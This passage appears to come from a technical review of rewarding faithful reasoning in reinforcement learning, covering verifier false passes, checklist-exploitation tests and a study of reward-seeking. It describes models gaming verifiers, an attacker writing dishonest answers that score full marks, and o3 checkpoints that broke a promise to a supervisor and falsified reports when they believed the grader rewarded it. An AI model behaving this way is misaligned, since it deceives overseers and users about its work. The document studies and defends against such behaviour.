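A designer can also start with a low weight on the auxiliary reward and raise it later, which gives the policy time to learn the task first. Xu and colleagues did this when they delayed their search agent's faithfulness reward. The problem with the sum remains, because if the proxy weight in the worked group rises from 0 to 2, C overtakes A once the weight passes 1.43.

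A gated auxiliary reward can safely take over much more of the training. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, trained a model to turn an image into a short list of facts, such as which objects it shows and how they relate. The model then answers the question a second time from the list alone. The main reward is for a correct first answer in the right format. The auxiliary reward is

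$$r = c' + \frac{c'}{1 + \lambda\,\ell}$$

where $c'$ is 1 if the second answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the length of the list relative to the average, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that rises from 0 to 1. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, a correct answer from a list of average length earns 1.5, one from a list half as long earns 1.67, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

Over the first 30% of training, the weight on the auxiliary reward rises from 0 to 1 while the weight on the main reward falls from 1 to 0. The policy trains on the auxiliary reward alone for the rest of the run, but $c'$ gates both terms, which reduces the risk. Chen and colleagues combine this schedule with GDPO, which was about 2 percentage points more accurate than GRPO on average. They did not test the schedule separately, so its contribution is unknown.

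### Setting the balance from the model's starting ability

The methods so far treat every wrong answer alike, but answering "I don't know" is better than inventing an answer. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into the task reward. Its models answer questions by combining facts from several documents. For some questions, a necessary document is missing, and the right response is "I don't know".

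Before training, the researchers measure how often the model is correct ($x_0$) and how often it hallucinates, meaning that it gives a wrong answer instead of declining ($y_0$). These two rates set the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{if the response is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it declines an answerable question} \\ -x_0 & \text{if it hallucinates} \end{cases}$$

Untrained, Llama-3.1-8B was correct on 54.1% of the MuSiQue benchmark and hallucinated on 32.8%. With those rates, a correct response would earn 0.328 and a hallucination would lose 0.541. On an answerable question, attempting an answer then pays on average only if its chance of being right exceeds

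$$\frac{x_0}{x_0 + y_0} = \frac{0.541}{0.541 + 0.328} \approx 62\%$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 59.2% and 16.3%, the threshold is 78%. A model that already hallucinates less needs higher confidence to answer.

Gui and colleagues prove that raising the expected reward also raises their main evaluation score, which measures improvement over the starting model. The proof doesn't cover GRPO's normalization of rewards within each group. If a group contains only correct and hallucinated answers, normalization cancels the rates $x_0$ and $y_0$, and the advantages are the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. The rates affect the advantages only when the group also includes refusals. In a group with one correct answer, one refusal and two hallucinations, the refusal gets an advantage of +0.51 with Llama's rates and +0.75 with Qwen's.

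Rewarding refusals separately also reduces one drawback of gating, because the policy can still learn from a group with no correct answer. If one rollout declines and three hallucinate, the refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

The other half of FaithRL assigns credit to individual reasoning steps. A verifier model checks whether each step rests on the evidence needed for the question. The final answer determines whether the rollout's advantage is positive or negative, and the verifier determines which steps that advantage applies to. In the version that worked best, a positive advantage reinforces only supported steps, and a negative one discourages only unsupported steps.

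Suppose each rollout in the worked group has ten steps and the proxy is the share of steps that the evidence supports. With correctness as the only reward, A and B have advantages of +1, and C and D have advantages of −1. The update then reinforces A's two supported steps and ignores the other eight, whereas a gate would have reinforced all ten. For C, the update discourages the one unsupported step and neither penalizes nor rewards the nine supported ones.

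The plain rates are a fairer test than the main evaluation score because that score has the same form as the reward. The rates are averages over three benchmarks that all include unanswerable questions. TruthRL is an earlier method with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

| Training | Llama, correct | Llama, hallucinated | Qwen, correct | Qwen, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
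| GRPO, correctness only | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% | 82.2% | 9.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

FaithRL had the lowest hallucination rate with both models. It was the most accurate method with Llama and slightly less accurate than GRPO with Qwen. Its new outcome reward and step-level credit worked much better together than apart. For Qwen, the outcome reward alone gave 79.8% correct and 8.8% hallucinated answers, no clear improvement on TruthRL's fixed reward values. Step-level credit alone gave 77.8% and 12.0%. Measuring the model's starting ability may therefore matter less than combining a penalty for hallucination with credit for individual steps.

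Training with FaithRL raised the share of Qwen's steps that the evidence supported from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO and TruthRL brought no meaningful change. Since FaithRL trains on this property, some of the rise could reflect steps that merely satisfy the verifier. The gain was 6.5 percentage points on maths problems unlike the training questions, where a model compared the steps with reference solutions.

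The verifier added only about 14% to the GPU time, but it can be used only when the facts each question requires are known. MuSiQue provides these facts because its questions are built from simpler ones, but few other datasets provide them. The verifier also checks only whether the steps are faithful to the source, not whether they produced the answer.

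## Testing whether the signal still tracks faithfulness

Every method for combining rewards relies on an accurate faithfulness score. Training can make the score less accurate because the policy changes while the verifier usually doesn't. Developers can check the score before training, monitor it during the run, and give the finished model a test it never trained on.

### Counting false passes before training

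Developers often choose a verifier by how often it agrees with human labels or a stronger judge. This agreement rate doesn't distinguish false fails, which withhold reward from good outputs, from false passes, which reinforce bad ones.

Suppose the criterion is that an explanation mentions the hint that changed the answer, and 20% of outputs truly meet it. The verifier credits 95% of those outputs, but also 10% of the others. For 1,000 outputs, the counts are:

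| | Credited | Not credited |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion met | 190 | 10 |
| Criterion not met | 80 | 720 |

The verifier is right about 910 outputs, so it is 91% accurate. Yet 80 of the 270 credits, or 30%, are wrong. If $p$ is the share of outputs that meet the criterion, $t$ the share of those that the verifier credits, and $f$ the share of the others that it credits, then

$$\text{share of credits that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

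Raising $t$ from 95% to 100% would lower this share only to 29%. Cutting $f$ from 10% to 1.25% would lower it to 5%.

Rare properties are much harder to reward correctly. If only 2% of outputs meet the criterion, the same verifier is still 90% accurate, but 84% of the outputs it rewards fail the criterion. Honest disclosure was about that rare in the algebra task that Ferreira and colleagues used, where only 2.7% of responses acknowledged using the forbidden solutions.

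Verifiers with similar agreement can differ in this respect. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agreed with their panel's majority on 91.0% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-20B on 90.4%. False passes made up 7.7% of all GPT-5-mini's verdicts but only 5.0% of GPT-OSS-20B's, so the verifier with slightly better agreement would hand out more undeserved reward. (These are shares of all verdicts. To get $f$, a developer would have to divide by the share of criteria that the outputs truly failed.)

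Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that false passes are the most important errors when a model judges AI agents, because a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail only leads to a retry. They refined a judge's instructions using attempts with known outcomes. On customer-service tasks, the new judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a generic judge. They acknowledge that overall agreement did not improve significantly. But the same three attempts account for both the drop in false passes and the difference in agreement, so the evidence for the drop is equally weak.

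### Why a good benchmark score may not last

A benchmark tests the verifier on a fixed set of outputs, but during training the policy shifts towards outputs that score well. With a vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$ tokens and a maximum length of $H$, there are $|\mathcal{V}|^H$ possible sequences. Pan and colleagues point out that a reward model is trained on only a tiny sample of these and has to extrapolate further as the policy changes. Even small changes in wording can change its scores.

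In the worked example, suppose the policy learns a phrase that raises $f$ from 10% to 30%, while the share of outputs that truly meet the criterion stays at 20%. The average reward rises from 0.27 to 0.43. The verifier's accuracy on the policy's outputs falls from 91% to 75%, and 56% of the credits are now wrong. The verifier would still score 91% on the old benchmark, because none of the benchmark's outputs contain the phrase.

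Benchmark accuracy was a poor guide in one of the experiments on RubricArmor, the method that repairs checklists before training. Yang and colleagues compared checklists that a model wrote in one attempt with those from TICK, an earlier method that breaks a prompt's requirements into separate checks. TICK's lists picked the better of two responses slightly more often (71.0% against 70.1%). After reinforcement learning, however, all three policies trained on TICK's lists had lower raw win rates on AlpacaEval than those trained on the one-attempt lists. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rates were 28.3% with TICK's lists and 32.9% with the one-attempt lists. After correction for response length, TICK was behind for two of the policies and slightly ahead for the third. On BiGGen-Bench, it was slightly ahead for all three. A difference of about one point in benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence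 of which checklist will work better as a reward. RubricArmor's seven-point lead in accuracy over the one-attempt lists did carry over to the trained policies.

People can test the verifier under conditions closer to training by sampling many outputs per prompt and checking only those with the highest scores. Training would reinforce these outputs most strongly.

### Attacking a checklist with impossible tasks

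A stronger test is to have a model search for bad answers that score well. RubricArmor does this to repair checklists, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does it to compare the models that write checklists.

Their benchmark has 169 tasks, each with a small set of documents and a question that pushes for a conclusion the documents can't support. An honest answer has to explain the problem. In some tasks, for example, the evidence is too thin, the question contains a false premise, or credible sources contradict each other. Each task also has a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must say and what it must not claim. The test has four steps:

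1. A model writes a checklist from the question and the documents. Its instructions don't mention that the question might be unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the checklist and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the checklist without knowing which is which.
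4. An oracle, also Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

If $J$ is the judge's score, $a^*$ the attacker's answer and $a_0$ the honest one, the checklist counts as exploited when

$$J(a^*) \ge J(a_0) \quad\text{and}\quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of whether it prevents infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients, so they don't support an exact figure. One criterion in a checklist written by Claude Sonnet still gave full marks for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained why the documents don't support a figure, scored 36.

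Qin and colleagues tested eleven models as checklist writers on 150 of the tasks. The attacker exploited 8% of the checklists written by Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate, and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. On 45 especially hard tasks, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose tasks on which at least two of three reference models had failed. But when they used checklists that followed the certificates, the attacker exploited none of the 45. The tasks can therefore be graded, and better criteria would have prevented these exploits.

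Reminding three of the models in the prompt to make sure that the checklist rewarded faithful handling of the evidence wasn't enough to prevent exploitation. On the hard tasks, the exploited share fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and that was before correcting for the three comparisons.

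Results also varied between checklists by the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six checklists for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 tasks the attacker exploited some of the six but not others. Developers should therefore test the specific checklists they will use for the reward, because a model can do well on average and still write some checklists that can be exploited.

A checklist could resist every attack on the impossible tasks by rewarding refusals. The benchmark therefore includes 48 answerable questions, 36 of which look like traps. One type asks for every item in a set, which sounds impossible but can be done because the set is limited. A good checklist should give high marks to a confident, correct answer to these questions. Qin and colleagues did not test the checklists written with the reminder in this way, so some of the improvement may come from rewarding caution too freely.

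The measured rates depend heavily on the oracle, the model in step 4. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the oracle and kept the same 45 checklists, attacks and scores. The exploited share was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two oracles flagged all 15 attacks that Opus had flagged, so Opus may just have been the most lenient. However, all three used the same certificates and could share their mistakes. In a separate check, human labels matched the oracle's in 38 of 40 cases. The test is much less reliable for estimating how often checklists fail than for finding particular flaws, which a developer can confirm by reading the answer.

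### What to record during training

Developers should log each part of the reward separately, since a rise in one can hide a fall in another, as it did in Verma's search agent. The diversity and length of answers are also easy to record. A rapid loss of diversity can precede a collapse like the one in which a model answered 0 to every question, and a sharp increase in length may mean the policy is padding its answers to satisfy a checklist.

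None of these signs is conclusive. A policy that is getting better at maths will also agree with itself more often, and a fuller answer may need to be longer. The developer therefore needs an evaluator that the policy never trains against, applied at regular intervals to the same set of prompts. The exploitation rate compares the training signal with such an evaluator on each criterion. But if the developer keeps using the evaluator's scores to choose settings and checkpoints, those choices will start to favor policies that benefit from its mistakes, so it's best to keep a different test for the final evaluation.

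### The self-internalization gap

An outside panel is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues needed verdicts from three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint. They also propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities:

1. At each checkpoint, they put the checklist in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
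2. They compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response when it can see the checklist, $\ell_{\text{with}}$.
3. They compute the same average for the same response with the checklist removed, $\ell_{\text{without}}$.
4. They average the difference over all the responses:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy generated the responses with the checklist in its context. If the average is −0.9 without the checklist and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2, and a typical token is about 18% less likely without the checklist. A gap of zero would mean that the checklist no longer makes the responses any more likely.

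The measure works because a model that can read the criteria is already good at meeting them. The untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it was shown the medical checklists, at least 0.45 more than when it couldn't see them. Its responses with the checklist are therefore a good target that doesn't depend on the verifier. If training teaches the policy to meet the criteria, its ordinary responses should become more like the target and the gap should shrink. If the policy learns to fool the verifier instead, there is no particular reason to expect the gap to shrink.

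In each of four training runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise early and then flatten will often correlate, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak verifier, this happened in the middle of training, and the gap then levelled off or widened while the verifier's score kept rising almost to the end.

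The gap can therefore help a developer decide when to stop training. In medical runs with the weak verifier and policies of three sizes, choosing a checkpoint by the gap gave the same result as choosing by the panel's score in two runs, and a checkpoint 75 steps earlier in the third. Choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while choosing by the training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. All of these losses are small, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

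They also considered two ways the gap could mislead. It would shrink if the responses written with the checklist got worse, but in the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's scores for these stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. It might also shrink just because the policy was learning to write long, checklist-like answers. However, medical responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak verifier, where the gap stopped shrinking, and to only 2.8 times with the strong one.

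A more serious limit is that the gap can't detect faults the checklist doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though the same panel usually preferred the untrained model when judging without the checklist. The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning the checklist, but not whether the checklist was a good training target.

### Testing the finished model

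The final test should work differently from the reward. If both use the same judge, word list or inserted hints, the policy may do well only because it has learned that particular test. The table lists a suggested alternative for each type of reward.

| Reward used in training | A test with a different mechanism |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Check accuracy on new questions with known answers, then see if a misleading hint sways every sample |
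| Answer recoverable from the reasoning | Alter a step in the reasoning and see if the answer changes |
| Explanation mentions an influential word | Have a second model use the explanation to predict answers to changed questions |
| Model's grade for its own work | Compare the grades with outside labels |
| Checklist | Check each sentence against the source, without the checklist |

A test that changes something needs a control for side effects, such as Mendi and Bent's replacement of reasoning with filler of the same length. Self-grading also needs a control, such as Africa and Ting's runs in which the grade had no effect on the reward. Repeated runs are just as important, because Mendi and Bent's apparent benefit was smaller than the variation between runs that differed only in random seed.

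People should check some of the trained policy's own outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts on responses from GPT-4 models that had never trained against these checklists. The panel agreed well with the experts, which supports using it to judge ordinary answers, but that agreement may not hold for answers from a policy that has learned to score well with a verifier.

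### Are the faithfulness tests themselves valid?

Reasoning faithfulness has no answer key, so the tests for it need validating too.

Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2023 that many of these tests actually measure self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with one another rather than with its internal workings. For example, Claude explains that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, although it didn't add them that way. If the question changes to 36 + 58, the answer should change from 95 to 94 and the explanation should change to match, so the explanation would pass such a test.

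The tests are still useful because a failure can be informative. If removing a hint reliably changes the answer, any claim in the explanation that the hint wasn't used is wrong. Passing is much weaker evidence because it shows only that no inconsistency appeared under that particular change.

Measures based on the model's internals need checking as well. Jia and colleagues compared several of them on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. As an external standard, they used the share of reasoning traces that acknowledged the hint's influence, which was 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. A good measure should therefore rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

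Measures based on gradients did so. They estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. Another measure blocks the model's access to its reasoning $C$ and records how far the distribution over answers $A$ shifts when only the prompt $P$ remains:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\bigr)$$

A larger shift should mean that the model relies more on its reasoning, but this measure wrongly rated DeepSeek's model as more faithful. The difference was statistically significant, so the error was unlikely to be due to chance. The gradient measures aren't fully validated either, because there were only two models to rank, and even a meaningless measure has a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly.

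A related measure blocks the prompt instead of the reasoning. In one trained model, its value depended strongly on how certain the model was of its answer. Reinforcement learning often makes a policy more certain, so this measure could change during training even if faithfulness did not.

Different faithfulness measures can also favor different explanations. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked models' explanations by two published faithfulness measures and used the top ones as examples in prompts. The measures often disagreed about which explanations to pick. Using the top-ranked explanations raised accuracy slightly on average, but could help or hurt depending on the measure, the task and the model. Accuracy isn't faithfulness, so this doesn't show which measure is better, but a developer who used either one as a reward would be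 training towards explanations that the other often doesn't favor.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to provide a common standard with *FaithCoT-Bench*. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 reasoning traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The models had answered questions on logic, facts, maths and biology.

| Final answer | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 |
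| Wrong | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, a reward for correct answers would reinforce unfaithful reasoning 23% of the time (185 of 790). It would also give no credit to traces with wrong answers, nearly half of which were faithful.

Shen and colleagues used the labels to test eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning. Some alter the trace, others use the model's token probabilities, and others ask a judge model. Detection was harder on subjects that require a lot of knowledge and for more advanced models, which developers most need to monitor.

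The labels have a basic weakness because the experts saw only the text. They looked for visible flaws, most often skipped steps and explanations that left out inconvenient evidence. They could easily label a complete but invented account as faithful, such as Claude's explanation of its addition, and might label an honest trace as unfaithful because it skips an obvious step. The experts' agreement was high (κ between 0.81 and 0.97), but it was measured after they had discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they couldn't resolve. A detector that matches these labels is good at finding visibly flawed reasoning, which is useful but doesn't establish that polished reasoning is faithful.

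### Does the model side with the grader?

A model might also pass a test because it has learned what graders like. In that case, its good behavior could disappear once it believes that the grader wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this by changing models' beliefs about what the grader rewards:

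1. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these, the grader rewards one behavior and the users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

Let $R_1$ be how often the first copy shows a behavior when the grader supposedly rewards it, and $R_2$ how often the second copy shows it when the grader supposedly rewards the opposite. Their main measure is

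$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model tends to side with the grader. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt also works badly, since models can identify this as a test. One model in the study sided with users because it predicted that graders would reward that.

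The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, while the balance between users, developers and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. So the models weren't just becoming more responsive to everything they had read in the documents.

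They then compared the earliest and latest checkpoints on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task, developers want honesty | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty, developers want the task finished | $\Delta$ |
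|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The values of $\Delta$ are calculated from the rounded percentages. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Its behavior changed because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint on a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

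To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please developers. The method identified the right target for the grader and developer models on all four sets of tasks. It was less successful with the user model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four. The researchers suspect that the training hadn't fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader. The method also detected an expected difference between the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the version trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

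The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. A weak result would also be hard to interpret, because models didn't always recall the documents while working.

The study measured whether models kept their promises and reported honestly, but its design could also test whether their explanations are faithful. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward disclosing a hint while developers want it left out, and the other would learn the reverse. If only the first copy disclosed its hints, the original model's candor would probably depend on expecting a reward.
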